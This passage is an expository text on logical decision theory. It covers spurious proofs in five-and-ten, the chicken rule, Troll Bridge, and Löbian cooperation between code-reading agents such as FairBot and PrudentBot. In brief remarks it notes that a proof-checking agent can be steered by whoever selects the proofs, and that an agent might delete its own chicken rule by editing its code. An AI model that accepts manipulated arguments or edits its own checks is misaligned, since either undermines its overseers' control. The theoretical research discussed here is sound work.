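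A real program has no oracle and would probably look at short proofs first. In plain five-and-ten this works, because the honest proofs are very short. But Slepnev (2012), in *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, pointed out that they become longer if the world runs a long and complicated calculation before paying out the 10. An honest proof has to trace the calculation to its end. A spurious proof only has to show that the agent never triggers it, so it may be much shorter. If the calculation ends in a payoff of 0 instead of 10, the same spurious proof leads the agent to the right choice by luck.

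In Slepnev's main example, a separate program, Q, searches for a proof and gives it to the agent, which checks it. If it is a valid proof that some action leads to payoff u and that every other action leads to at most u, the agent takes that action. The payoff is 5 for action 1 and 10 for any other action. Let X be the statement that action 1 leads to a payoff of 5 and every other action leads to at most 5, and let Q go through all proofs until it finds a proof of X. If X is provable, Q finds a proof, the agent takes action 1, and X is true. By Löb's theorem, X is provable, so the agent gets 5.

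Q gives the agent only valid proofs, and the agent checks each one. Q does damage by being selective, skipping every honest proof as it searches for X. An agent that accepts any valid argument from outside can therefore be manipulated by whoever chooses the arguments. Slepnev worried that a designer might build a searcher like Q by accident.

### A false premise implies anything

Material implication causes all of these failures. It cannot express what would have happened if a shut window had been opened. Similarly, if the agent leaves the $10, "A() = 10 → U() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0" are both true. The agent uses such implications to compare its possible actions, but they carry no information about the actions it rejects.

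A choice rule of type (A → B) → A avoids this because it takes a model of the world as input, while the agent in the five-and-ten problem has to derive one.

Probabilities have a similar problem. An agent usually evaluates an action by calculating the probability of each outcome given that action, P(B|A) = P(A and B)/P(A). If the agent knows it won't take the action, P(A) = 0 and the result is 0/0. Demski and Garrabrant argue that if the agent is slightly uncertain about its own behaviour, the fraction is defined but still not sensible. In their example, an agent almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. It expects going right to end badly because it would be insane in those cases, so it can go left for this reason without having learned anything about the right path.

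When people talk about what would have happened, they usually mean events that could have gone differently. But a deterministic program's output is a fact of arithmetic, so if the program returns 5, "A() = 10" is as impossible as 2 + 2 = 5. Demski and Garrabrant call reasoning about such cases "counterlogical" and note that most existing accounts of counterfactuals don't cover it.

### The chicken rule

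A false premise implies everything, so one remedy is to stop PA from proving that the premise is false. Vladimir Nesov suggested a rule that does this, and *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev, 2011) builds it into an agent that can use an oracle to check what PA proves.

1. If PA proves A() ≠ a for some action a, take a at once.
2. Otherwise, for each action a, find a payoff u such that PA proves A() = a → U() = u. If some action has none, give up.
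3. Take the action with the highest u.

The first step is the chicken rule, which Slepnev described as playing chicken with the universe. In five-and-ten, the agent first checks whether PA proves A() ≠ 5, and if it does, the agent takes the $5. If there were such a proof, PA could also prove that the proof exists and that the agent acts on it. PA would then prove A() = 5 as well and be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove A() ≠ 5.

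For the bill that comes second, the argument needs a little more than consistency. If PA proved A() ≠ 10, it could also prove that step 1 applies, and so that the agent takes the $5 by the chicken rule. The agent does this only if PA also proves A() ≠ 5, and hence only if PA is inconsistent. PA would therefore have proved its own inconsistency. A consistent system can do that, but what it proves is then false, so the system is unsound. Slepnev first wrote that the system would be inconsistent, and changed this to "unsound" after a reader pointed out the mistake.

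The world-by-world procedure for calculating an agent's behaviour gives the same answer.

| World | □(A() ≠ 5) | □(A() ≠ 10) | The agent takes | Because of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true | $5 | chicken rule |
| 1 | false | true | $10 | chicken rule |
| 2 | false | false | $10 | comparison of payoffs |
| 3 | false | false | $10 | comparison of payoffs |

From world 2 on, PA has not ruled out taking either bill, so the agent finds only the implications that give each bill's true payoff. If PA proved both "A() = 10 → U() = 10" and "A() = 10 → U() = 0", it would also have proved that the agent doesn't take the $10, since the payoff can't be both 10 and 0.

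Slepnev used Newcomb's problem as an example. A predictor fills one box with $1,000,000 if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty. A second box always holds $1,000. In Slepnev's program, the predictor runs A(). PA proves from the world's code that taking one box yields 1,000,000 and taking both yields 1,000, so the agent takes one box.

The rule resembles a search order, and Benson-Tilsen proved that it is the only order that finds the best action whatever the true payoffs are. For every action, the agent must first try either the highest possible payoff or an imaginary payoff above all the others. PA can prove that an action yields an imaginary payoff only if it also proves that the agent won't take that action, but the agent would then choose it.

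He was not happy with the result. An agent that follows the rule sabotages its own self-knowledge, and might delete the rule if it could edit its code. It is also unclear how to extend the rule to probabilities. A rule of taking any action that has probability 0 may only raise that probability to an infinitesimal.

The proof also relies on the oracle. In the comments on *Decision Theory*, a 2018 post by abramdemski and Garrabrant, Garrabrant noted that the rule assumes the system has already drawn every conclusion that follows from what it has proved. A program that searches haphazardly might never prove "I take the $5", so it would never trigger the rule. It could still prove "I take the $5 and 1 + 1 = 2" and complete the spurious argument from there.

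In the table, the agent takes the $5 only at world 0, where PA is inconsistent, so what PA can prove about taking the $5 depends entirely on what happens at that world. This is harmless in five-and-ten, because the $5 bill is worth 5 at world 0 too. But if an action's payoff depends on whether PA is consistent, the agent will judge the action by the wrong case, the one where PA is inconsistent.

### Troll Bridge

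Abram Demski described such a case in *Troll Bridge*, crediting the results to Sam Eisenstat. An agent wants to get across a river. It can wade, for a payoff of 0, or cross a bridge, for a payoff of 10. If the agent crosses the bridge "for a dumb reason", a troll blows it up and the payoff is −10. In the first version, the troll blows up the bridge exactly when the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. As far as anyone knows, PA is consistent, so the bridge is safe.

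Let C be the statement that the agent crosses. The simplest version of the agent crosses if PA proves C → U() = 10 and wades otherwise. It has no explicit chicken rule but behaves as if it had one because, as with the direct version, a proof that it won't cross would make it cross. Let L be the statement C → U() = −10.

1. Assume □L and C.
2. Since the agent crosses, PA proves C → U() = 10. Together with □L, this gives □¬C.
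3. PA can also verify that the proof of C → U() = 10 exists, and hence that the agent crosses, so □C.
4. □C and □¬C give □⊥. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U() = −10.
5. Dropping the assumption C leaves L, and dropping □L leaves □L → L, which PA has now proved.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves L.

PA therefore proves that the bridge blows up if the agent crosses, so the agent wades. Demski's write-up applies Löb's theorem before dropping the assumption that the agent crosses, and a commenter objected that this is invalid in general. Dropping the assumption first, as in step 5, repairs the proof.

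A table confirms the result.

| World | PA inconsistent | □(C → U() = 10) | Crosses | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | yes | true | yes | −10 |
| 1 | no | false | no | 0 |
| 2 | no | false | no | 0 |

The agent crosses only at world 0, and there the troll is waiting. L is true at every world, so it is a theorem.

In five-and-ten, PA proved that the agent would leave the $10, and the absurd payoff followed from that. In Troll Bridge, a consistent PA never proves that the agent won't cross. Löb's theorem applies to the implication "if I cross, the outcome is bad" itself, and the chicken rule doesn't prevent this.

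Apart from its story, this example is the one in *A counterexample to an informal conjecture on proof length and logical counterfactuals*, where action 1 yields 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't, and action 2 yields 5. Eisenstat traced the fault to the inference from the action back to the proof search that caused it (steps 2 and 3 above). To find what an action would lead to in a causal diagram, one cuts the arrows into the action and follows only the arrows out of it. Eisenstat concluded that logic does not yet have a good counterpart to this operation.

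### Is the refusal a mistake?

Demski objected to this agent's reasoning, not to its choice to wade. The agent acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that the bridge is safe because it can't prove that PA is consistent. But an agent that doesn't know whether PA is consistent should be unsure what would happen on the bridge, and this one is certain that the bridge would blow up. It also reasons as if it could make PA inconsistent by walking across.

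The first commenter thought the reasoning sounded sane in plain English: if I cross, I must have proved that crossing is a good idea, which means I have proved that I am consistent, so I am inconsistent and the bridge blows up.

Demski answered with a chess example. A player sees that moving her queen into danger forces checkmate in four moves. But she reasons that only poor players move their queen into danger, and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so she decides against the move. She has judged the move by what it would reveal about her instead of its effect on the board. After a long exchange, Demski conceded that it can be reasonable to expect more bad moves after a bad-looking one. He still objected to the circular case, where the move looks bad only because bad moves would follow it, and they would follow it only because it is a bad move. He said he might decide that the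 proof-based agent was closer to the reasonable case than to the circular one.

He then based his argument on an agent that uses probabilities. It is certain of whatever PA proves, and it follows three rules. If its probability of crossing is 0, it crosses, which is the chicken rule again. If its probability of not crossing is 0, it doesn't cross. Otherwise it takes the action with the higher expected payoff, and wades if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first rule.

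Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10, and the agent crosses. It can't have crossed for the expected payoff, since it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. So it crossed because of the first rule, and the bridge blows up. Again, a proof that crossing leads to −10 would make that statement true, so by Löb's theorem there is such a proof.

This agent should be able to take a calculated risk, but it doesn't weigh the risk of crossing because it is certain that crossing would cause the explosion. It would wade even if the explosion lost it only 0.000001 and a safe crossing still gained it 10. This is a stronger case than the first because we can no longer excuse the agent by saying that it acts only on proofs.

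Some commenters still defended the refusal. One argued that an agent using PA must take seriously the possibility that PA is inconsistent, and that whether it is inconsistent "depends" on the agent's actions as much as on anything else. If the agent's source code implies that it won't cross and it crosses anyway, PA is inconsistent. Demski did not find this absurd in itself, but he objected that the agent expects an explosion only because it expects one, and that agents that think this way do badly.

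Another commenter suggested that an observer should rely on the implication but the agent should not. Someone who knows the code and sees the agent step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, because this program crosses only if PA is inconsistent. When deciding, the agent should consider only what its crossing would cause.

The distinction seems right, and it explains why both sides can accept the same theorem. L is true of this program. But a program that just says "cross" would walk over the same bridge and collect 10, so anyone choosing a program for this river would choose that one. The defenders can reply that the troll punishes one particular way of reasoning, and that one can build such a trap for any agent. Demski did adjust the troll to fit the agent. After a reader pointed out that the argument depends on what the agent does by default, he made the troll also punish crossing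 by default. He said his verdict on the proof-based agent depended almost entirely on whether it is unreasonable for the agent to think it controls PA's consistency.

### Other repairs

One way to avoid all this is for the agent to reason about other programs instead of itself. Benson-Tilsen noted that the agent could work out the payoff other programs would receive for taking each action, and would get the right answers wherever the payoff depends only on the action. He didn't pursue this approach because he wanted agents that can use logic to recognise copies of themselves. Replacing the agent in one place leaves its copies unchanged, and finding all of them is a large part of the problem. Demski and Garrabrant make the related point that five-and-ten looks so easy to people because they imagine a different agent in the problem, and so have already separated the agent from the rest of the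 world.

Random exploration is more familiar from machine learning. An agent that sometimes takes the $10 at random will see that it gets $10. Demski and Garrabrant accept that this often works, provided the agent can't predict when it will explore. However, acting at random can have different results from acting reliably. Their example is an applicant for a security guard job whose interviewer can read the applicant's source code. The interviewer might not foresee or punish a single random theft, but would never hire an applicant who steals as a policy.

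A commenter on the 2018 post proposed an exploration probability so small that it never matters in practice. Garrabrant replied with a version of five-and-ten in which the agent has a twin with the same code, and both get nothing if they choose differently. Even if the agent ignores every proof about its own choice, it can still prove by Löb's theorem that its twin takes the $5, so it would get nothing for taking the $10.

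Exploration doesn't get agents across Troll Bridge either, if the troll counts a random crossing as a dumb reason. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before proving them. Demski reported without proof that an exploring agent based on it may cross safely for a long time, collecting 10 each time, until it finds the proof based on Löb's theorem and never chooses to cross again. An agent that learns only from rewards and does no logical reasoning can avoid this, if it starts out expecting a high enough reward from crossing.

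Another group of proposals tried to tell genuine implications from spurious ones by the length of their proofs. Garrabrant conjectured informally that if A → B has a short proof and A → not-B has only much longer ones, then B is what would really happen if A were true. Eisenstat's example refutes this when the agent's search has a limit on proof length, because the wrong implication then has the shorter proof. The proof of "A() = 1 → U() = 0" is short, and its length grows only with the logarithm of the limit. PA can also prove the intuitively correct "A() = 1 → U() = 10", with a proof that traces the agent's computation and shows that it takes action 2. But every proof of this implication is longer than the limit, since otherwise the agent would have found it and taken action 1.

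*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* revived the idea using a measure of distance between statements, but according to a note added later, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version too. *Counterfactual Induction* makes proof-length counterfactuals precise in a variant of logical induction, so that questions about impossible worlds have definite answers. Those answers may still be wrong, and Demski wrote that Troll Bridge was originally invented as an objection to proof-length counterfactuals.

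A reader of *Troll Bridge* suggested that the agent should notice when a line of thought is about to do harm, and stop or go back to its earlier beliefs. Demski objected that the harmful proof is short, so the agent would have to stop very early, before its beliefs were any good. Demski also objected that an agent that goes back to its earlier beliefs must either remember why, and so still have the dangerous information, or forget, and so risk repeating the same reasoning.

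These proposals lack a general account of reasoning from impossible premises. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) raised the possibility that no satisfactory method exists, and the question of exactly which laws of logic fail when one supposes that a program returns something it doesn't. *Functional Decision Theory* (2017) bases its whole theory on such suppositions. It acknowledges that it has no satisfying account of them, but offers some reassurance by noting that people manage with rough heuristics.

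Demski's own answer was to stop deriving counterfactuals from implications. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes this as a "subjective theory" of counterfactuals and explains how it lets an agent cross the bridge. Suppose PA proves that crossing leads to −10. The earlier agents could then have crossed only because of the chicken rule. Under the subjective theory, an agent may still expect 10 from crossing, so it might cross for that ordinary reason, and the troll would leave the bridge intact. A proof that crossing leads to −10 would therefore no longer guarantee that outcome, so Löb's theorem does not apply and there is no such proof. The agent is free to cross, and its expectations never conflict with anything it has proved.

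In the discussion under *Troll Bridge*, Demski added that such expectations should come from experience, such as having crossed many similar bridges, and that they must be accurate for the actions the agent actually takes. A reader was uneasy about an agent that would act against a proof, even a hypothetical one. Demski accepted this drawback because any agent whose expectations always follow what it can prove will refuse to cross.

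## Two or more agents that can read each other's code

In five-and-ten, a self-fulfilling proof cost the agent $5. When two agents reason about each other, they can instead find a self-fulfilling proof that both cooperate.

The usual setting is the Prisoner's Dilemma, played once. Each of two players either cooperates or defects, and the payoffs to one of them are:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
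|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0 |
| Defect | 3 | 1 |

A player gets 1 more by defecting, whatever the other player does, so two players who defect for this reason get 1 each when they could have had 2 each by cooperating. Barasz and colleagues trace the argument for cooperating to Anatol Rapoport in the 1960s. In J. V. Howard's version, two rational players in the same position are like two good students working out the same sum. They will reach the same answer, so the choice is between 2 each and 1 each.

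Players may be less alike than they think, though, and Howard's students have no way to check. In the 1980s the economist Ken Binmore suggested treating players as programs that exchange their code before the game. Binmore still considered cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma irrational, but exchanging code lets each player decide whether to cooperate based on the other's program.

### Copies and simulations

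Howard and R. Preston McAfee each found a program that cooperates if its opponent's code is identical to its own and defects otherwise. Barasz and colleagues call it CliqueBot. Two copies cooperate and get 2 each. Neither programmer gains by submitting a different program, because CliqueBot would defect against it and it would get at most 1. Moshe Tennenholtz called such a pair of programs a program equilibrium.

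An extra space in one program's code prevents this cooperation. Howard wrote his program in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two original CliqueBots would defect against each other. A programmer could give a CliqueBot a list of acceptable opponents, but LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues point out in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem* that the programmers would still have to anticipate one another.

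Running the opponent's code to see what it does seems more flexible, but if the opponent does the same, each program simulates the other simulating it, and neither finishes. Caspar Oesterheld's remedy is to cooperate outright with a small probability and simulate otherwise, so the chain of simulations eventually stops. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2025) extends this approach to games with three or more players and describes it as more practical than searching for proofs.

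We also can't just specify that each player does whatever the other does, because the conditions A ↔ B and B ↔ A hold whether both cooperate or both defect. If the first player copies the second but the second does the opposite of the first, no pair of actions satisfies the conditions. If each player's specification mentions the other's action only inside a box, there is exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence.

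### Why two FairBots cooperate

FairBot cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it. Barasz and colleagues credit the idea to a 2010 post by Vladimir Slepnev. We already know that FairBot cooperates with its exact copy, since A ↔ □A is a Henkin sentence, but CliqueBot also cooperates with its own copy. The more interesting match is between two FairBots written by different programmers in different languages. Let A be the statement that the first cooperates and B the statement that the second does. Then A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A.

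1. From the two programs' code, PA proves □B → A and □A → B.
2. So PA proves that □A and □B together imply "A and B".
3. A proof of "A and B" contains a proof of each part, so □(A and B) implies □A and □B.
4. Therefore □(A and B) → (A and B).
5. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "A and B".

Each FairBot searches for a proof of the other's cooperation and finds one, so they get 2 each.

These programs cooperate with each other because each needs a proof to cooperate and otherwise defects. If each program instead defects when PA proves that its opponent defects, and otherwise cooperates, then both defect, even though such a program sounds friendlier than FairBot. The two programs satisfy ¬A ↔ □¬B and ¬B ↔ □¬A, so the proof is the same five steps with ¬A and ¬B in place of A and B.

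The two FairBots can use different axioms. They still cooperate if both of their proof systems prove everything that some common system proves, the common system can verify this, and Löb's theorem applies to the common system. For example, one FairBot might search for proofs in PA+1 and the other in PA plus the axiom that PA is *inconsistent*. These systems contradict each other, but the five steps use only what PA proves, so the programs cooperate.

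### Why FairBot is never exploited

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot cooperates only if there is a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it. If PA is sound, meaning that everything provable in it is true, the opponent does cooperate, so FairBot never gets the payoff of 0.

FairBot needs a sound proof system, because a consistent but unsound one can lead it to cooperate with an opponent that defects. One example is the FairBot whose axioms include "PA is inconsistent." Suppose its opponent cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. This FairBot immediately proves that the opponent cooperates, so it cooperates. But PA is consistent, so the opponent defects.

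PA also cannot prove that an ordinary FairBot is safe. It proves A → □B, but proving A → B requires another instance of □B → B. Against DefectBot, which always defects, that instance is the consistency of PA. PA+1 can prove that FairBot is safe against DefectBot, but not against the opponent that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent. Against that opponent, A is equivalent to □□⊥ and B to □⊥, so to prove A → B, PA+1 would have to prove its own consistency. Stronger systems in the series PA+2, PA+3 and so on fail in the same way against other opponents. We have to judge FairBot's safety from outside these systems, by trusting that what PA proves is true.

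FairBot defects against DefectBot, as it should. CooperateBot always cooperates, and PA easily proves this, so FairBot cooperates with it and gets 2, though it would have gotten 3 by defecting.

### PrudentBot

LaVictoire and colleagues think that admiring FairBot for not taking advantage of CooperateBot treats CooperateBot too much like a person. They imagine someone with a cold who is deciding whether to go out and risk infecting friends. The virus could "defect" by mutating into something that puts its host in hospital, but it almost certainly won't. With suitable payoffs, this is a Prisoner's Dilemma against a CooperateBot, yet nobody feels obliged to cooperate with the virus by spreading it.

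If the player cared about the virus as much as about friends, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. This seems a fair answer to the moral worry, since payoffs are supposed to include everything the player cares about.

PrudentBot is a program that cooperates only if both of these hold:

- PA proves that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot.

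The second test screens out opponents that cooperate with anyone. Let B* be the statement that the opponent cooperates with DefectBot. Then PrudentBot's specification is

A ↔ □B and □(¬□⊥ → ¬B*).

Against each of four opponents, it simplifies as follows:

| Opponent | B* is equivalent to | PrudentBot's specification becomes | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | true | A ↔ □□⊥ | defects |
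| DefectBot | false | A ↔ □⊥ | defects |
| FairBot | □⊥ | A ↔ □B | cooperates |
| PrudentBot | □⊥ | A ↔ □B | cooperates |

In the last two rows, the opponent defects against DefectBot if PA is consistent, and PA+1 can prove that it defects, so the second test succeeds. This leaves A ↔ □B and B ↔ □A, and the five-step proof for two FairBots applies unchanged.

With PA alone, the second test would fail in both rows, because PA cannot prove ¬□⊥. PrudentBot would defect against FairBot and even against itself. Moving *both* tests to PA+1 would not help, because PrudentBot would cooperate with DefectBot exactly if □□⊥, and PA+1 cannot disprove □□⊥. The second test has to use a stronger system than the first. A much stronger system lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it less safe.

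PrudentBot is also unexploitable, since it never cooperates without a proof in PA that its opponent does. Assuming that PA is sound, the payoffs to the program on the left are:

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
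| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Among these five programs, only CliqueBot ever scores higher than PrudentBot would against the same opponent, and only when that opponent is an exact copy of CliqueBot. Two PrudentBots are in equilibrium, as are two FairBots. No program can get 3 from an unexploitable opponent, so neither programmer can improve on 2 by switching to another program.

PrudentBot is more sensitive than FairBot to which axioms other programs use. Suppose it plays against a FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 instead of PA. This FairBot also defects against DefectBot, but PA+1 can't prove that without proving its own consistency. PrudentBot's second test therefore fails, and both programs defect. In *Comparing Payor and Löb*, Demski considers this kind of sensitivity a practical problem for cooperation based on Löb's theorem. Someone who is confident that PA and PA+1 are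 both sound shouldn't care much which one the other player uses, but the difference can decide whether the two cooperate.

### What such programs can and cannot achieve

FairBot and PrudentBot are examples of what Barasz and colleagues call modal agents. A modal agent chooses its action based on what can be proved about how its opponent acts against it and, in some cases, against simpler modal agents. Its rank measures how far it relies on these simpler agents. An agent of rank 0 can use only how the opponent acts against the agent itself, while one of rank 1 can also use how the opponent acts against agents of rank 0. CooperateBot, DefectBot and FairBot have rank 0. PrudentBot has rank 1 because its choice also depends on what can be proved about how its opponent acts against DefectBot.

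Barasz and colleagues proved that the formulas of two modal agents determine the result of their match, so the rest of the code makes no difference. They also proved that modal agents treat two opponents alike if PA proves that the opponents act alike against everyone. CliqueBot cooperates with its exact copy but not with a reworded version, so it is not a modal agent.

A modal agent's formula may also refer to what is provable about the agent's own action. This gives the agent no new abilities, because the fixed point theorem lets us remove those references, just as we can rewrite Payor's version of the specification, A ↔ □(□A → B), as A ↔ □B.

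PrudentBot's appeal to DefectBot looks like a trick, and one might hope to find a modal agent of rank 0 that does the same job. There isn't one. Any agent of rank 0 that achieves mutual cooperation with FairBot must also cooperate with CooperateBot:

1. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the agent cooperates with it, so there is such a proof.
2. PA can verify that this proof exists, so it also proves that FairBot cooperates with the agent.
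3. PA proves the same about CooperateBot.
4. The agent's action depends only on what is provable about how its opponent acts against it. FairBot and CooperateBot both provably cooperate, so the agent treats them alike.

To tell the two apart, the agent has to look at how they act against someone else.

Barasz and colleagues also asked whether some program is the best possible. None does as well as possible against every opponent, because for any program X, some opponent cooperates with every program except X. The problem remains when the contest is restricted to modal agents. If two modal agents ever act differently against some modal agent, there is a modal agent that cooperates with the first and defects against the second. For example, TrollBot cooperates with agents that provably cooperate with DefectBot, so it cooperates with CooperateBot and defects against FairBot and PrudentBot.

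Whether a program called JustBot can be exploited depends on which opponents we allow. JustBot cooperates with an opponent if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with *FairBot*, whose code JustBot contains. It therefore does the same thing as FairBot against every opponent. An opponent that cooperates only with that particular FairBot can exploit JustBot by defecting while JustBot cooperates. No modal agent can do this, since modal agents cannot tell JustBot from FairBot.

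A third difficulty is that some opponents can't be told apart from DefectBot until late in the world-by-world tables. The program WaitFairBot(K) defects at worlds 0 to K whatever its opponent does, just as DefectBot does. A modal agent that has settled on defecting against DefectBot before world K therefore also defects against WaitFairBot(K) at world K. WaitFairBot(K) cooperates only if its opponent cooperates at that world and all later ones, so it never cooperates with such an agent.

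So any modal agent that defects against DefectBot fails to cooperate with WaitFairBot(K) once K is large enough. For the same reason, WaitFairBot(K), as the paper defines it, doesn't cooperate with its own copy either. Missing out on WaitFairBot(K)'s cooperation is a small loss compared with being exploited by DefectBot.

Barasz and colleagues consider PrudentBot good enough for the modal agents likely to come up in practice, since nobody would write a TrollBot except to make a point. They did not conclude that intelligent agents will cooperate in real dilemmas, because their programs exchange code with perfect reliability and even versions with limited proof search might need impractically long computations.

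### Is FairBot the only one?

The program A ↔ □□B is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, so FairBot is not the only program with both properties. The commenter who gave this counterexample in *Is there only one FairBot?* also found, working with Claude, that FairBot is the only such program of rank 0 with one level of boxes.

At one level, the action of a program of rank 0 can depend on whether PA proves that its opponent cooperates and whether PA proves that its opponent defects. This gives four possible cases with two possible actions in each, so there are 2⁴ = 16 programs.

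| PA proves that the opponent | An unexploitable program | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | may do either | if PA is sound, the opponent cooperates |
| defects | must defect | the opponent could be DefectBot |
| (neither) | must defect | the opponent could be one that cooperates exactly when PA is inconsistent |
| both cooperates and defects | may do either | this happens only if PA is inconsistent |

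Two free choices remain, so there are four unexploitable programs, the same four that the commenter listed:

- A ↔ ⊥, which always defects.
- A ↔ □⊥, which cooperates only if PA is inconsistent.
- A ↔ (□B and ¬□⊥), which cooperates if PA is consistent and proves that the opponent cooperates.
- A ↔ □B, which is FairBot.

The first two don't cooperate with themselves. The third looks like a more careful FairBot, but its caution makes it defect against itself. For its copy to cooperate with it, PA would have to prove that it cooperates, and hence that PA is consistent. So of these agents, only FairBot cooperates with itself.

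The agent defined by A ↔ □□B is also unexploitable and cooperates with itself. If it cooperates, PA proves □B, so if PA is sound, □B is true and therefore B is too. When it plays against itself, A is equivalent to □□A. Since □A implies □□A, PA proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A.

PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot but defects against this program, because PA+1 cannot prove that the program defects against DefectBot. The commenter listed other counterexamples, including the version of FairBot that searches for proofs in PA+1 and programs with three or more boxes in front of B.

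The post's author replied in *Is there only one FairBot?* that this gap in what PA+1 can prove also keeps it from proving the new program unexploitable. That is true, but PA+1 can't prove FairBot unexploitable either. The difference is only in the match against DefectBot, where PA+1 can prove that FairBot isn't exploited but can't prove this of the new program. The author had hoped to enumerate all the inequivalent programs, by levels of boxes within each rank and then by rank.

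### Groups of three or more

Three FairBots can cooperate in much the same way as two. If each cooperates when PA proves that the other two do, then a PA proof that all three cooperate would make them cooperate, and by Löb's theorem such a proof exists. Critch's *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem* gives a different condition, which uses Payor's lemma and lets each agent have its own proof system.

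Let A, B and C be the statements that the three agents cooperate, and let E be "A and B and C". The boxes □_A, □_B and □_C stand for provability in the three agents' systems, each of which extends PA. Let □_E X mean that all three systems prove X. The conditions are:

- □_A(□_E E → E) → A
- □_B(□_E E → E) → B
- □_C(□_E E → E) → C

Critch (2023), in *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language*, calls a group trustworthy if it will in fact cooperate once it has verified that it will. That is the formula □_E E → E. Each agent therefore joins in once its own system proves that the group is trustworthy. If PA can verify all three conditions, then PA proves E:

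1. Suppose □_E(□_E E → E), so that all three systems prove that the group is trustworthy.
2. Then each agent's condition applies, which gives A, B and C, and therefore E.
3. PA has now proved □_E(□_E E → E) → E.
4. This is the hypothesis of Payor's lemma, with □_E as the box, so PA proves E.

□_E obeys the first two rules for □, as step 4 requires. All three systems prove everything PA proves, and if all three prove both X → Y and X, they all prove Y.

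Payor's own proposals in *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* use a single box. In one of them, each agent cooperates if it can prove that the others would cooperate given a proof that it cooperates, so the first agent's condition is □(□A → (B and C)) → A. The proof removes one agent at a time. Assuming □C, the first two agents' conditions depend only on each other, so both cooperate. This shows that □C → (A and B), which is what the third agent needs to prove in order to cooperate.

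Another proposal gives the decision to a shared process X. Each agent cooperates if PA proves that X activates, and X activates if PA proves that □X would make everyone cooperate. The agents' conditions make this easy to prove, so X activates and they all cooperate. Payor liked the proposal's simplicity but warned that it is open to manipulation if the group doesn't check the shared process reliably.

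All these groups already know what "cooperate" means. Demski points out that this makes Critch's strategy a fixed plan for a known game, not yet a general way to make decisions. Barasz and colleagues earlier raised a harder case, in which three agents must agree on how to divide a prize and lose it if no majority agrees. None of the agents above would know which division to try to prove.

Readers of Critch's post noticed that an agent could cooperate because it had proved that the group will never agree to cooperate. If it proves ¬□_E E, meaning that no argument for cooperation convinces everyone, it has also proved □_E E → E, which is its condition for cooperating. Payor gave the same answer as for two players, that a consistent system never proves that something is unprovable in that system.

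The answer works if all the agents use the same system, but Critch's theorem allows them to differ. Suppose the first agent uses PA+1, while the second uses PA and always defects. Then E is provably false, so □_E E could hold only if PA were inconsistent, which an axiom of PA+1 rules out. The first agent therefore proves that no argument convinces everyone, and it cooperates while the second defects. If the third agent uses PA+1, the same happens to it.

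An agent following Critch's condition can therefore be exploited by an outsider with a weaker system. This is consistent with the theorem, which applies only when all three agents meet their conditions. Requiring all three systems, not just the agent's own, to prove □_E E → E would remove the problem. Payor's lemma would still apply, and by the internal form of Löb's theorem an agent would cooperate only if all three systems proved E. So if an agent cooperated and at least one of the systems was sound, E would be true.

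Payor suspected the oddity comes from letting □ stand for proofs of any length. A system can show that a statement has no proof shorter than some limit, and he thought this was the more sensible way to understand what an agent can rule out.

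## Agents with limited time to search for proofs

FairBot defects only after ruling out infinitely many candidate proofs, so no computer could run it. A program that must answer needs a limit on the length of the proofs it considers. Let □[k] X mean that PA proves X in at most k characters. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, counts characters instead of lines because even a proof with few lines can contain a line too long to store. Critch also allows abbreviations for long formulas and binary notation for numbers, so writing k takes about lg k characters, where lg is the logarithm to base 2.

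Löb's theorem fails if we simply replace □ with □[k]. For any particular k, PA proves □[k] X → X for every X, true or false. There are only finitely many texts of up to k characters, so a finite calculation in PA settles whether any of them is a proof of X. If one is, then X is a theorem and the implication follows. If none is, PA proves that □[k] X is false, so the implication holds because its premise is false. If Löb's theorem held for □[k], PA would therefore prove every X, including 0 = 1.

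These calculations may get longer as k grows, so a bounded version of the theorem needs a stronger condition, a single proof that covers every k.

### What each step costs

The three rules for □ all need limits on proof length:

| Without limits | With limits |
|---|---|
| If ⊢ X, then ⊢ □X | If PA proves X in k characters, then ⊢ □[k] X |
| □(X → Y) → (□X → □Y) | □[a](X → Y) → (□[b] X → □[a + b + c] Y), for some constant c |
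| □X → □□X | □[k] X → □[V(k)] □[k] X |

V(k) is the number of characters it takes to verify a k-character proof in PA. The verification goes through the proof line by line, so it may take more than k characters. So □[k] X does not in general imply □[k] □[k] X. Critch expects V(k) to be at most a constant multiple of k in a well-designed system, because checking a line mostly means comparing strings of symbols.

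Applying a general theorem to a particular case also makes the proof longer, but only modestly. If PA proves "φ(k) for all k" in N characters, it can prove φ(k) for a particular k in about 2N + lg k characters, plus a constant. For k = 10¹², lg k is only about 40.

### The bounded theorem

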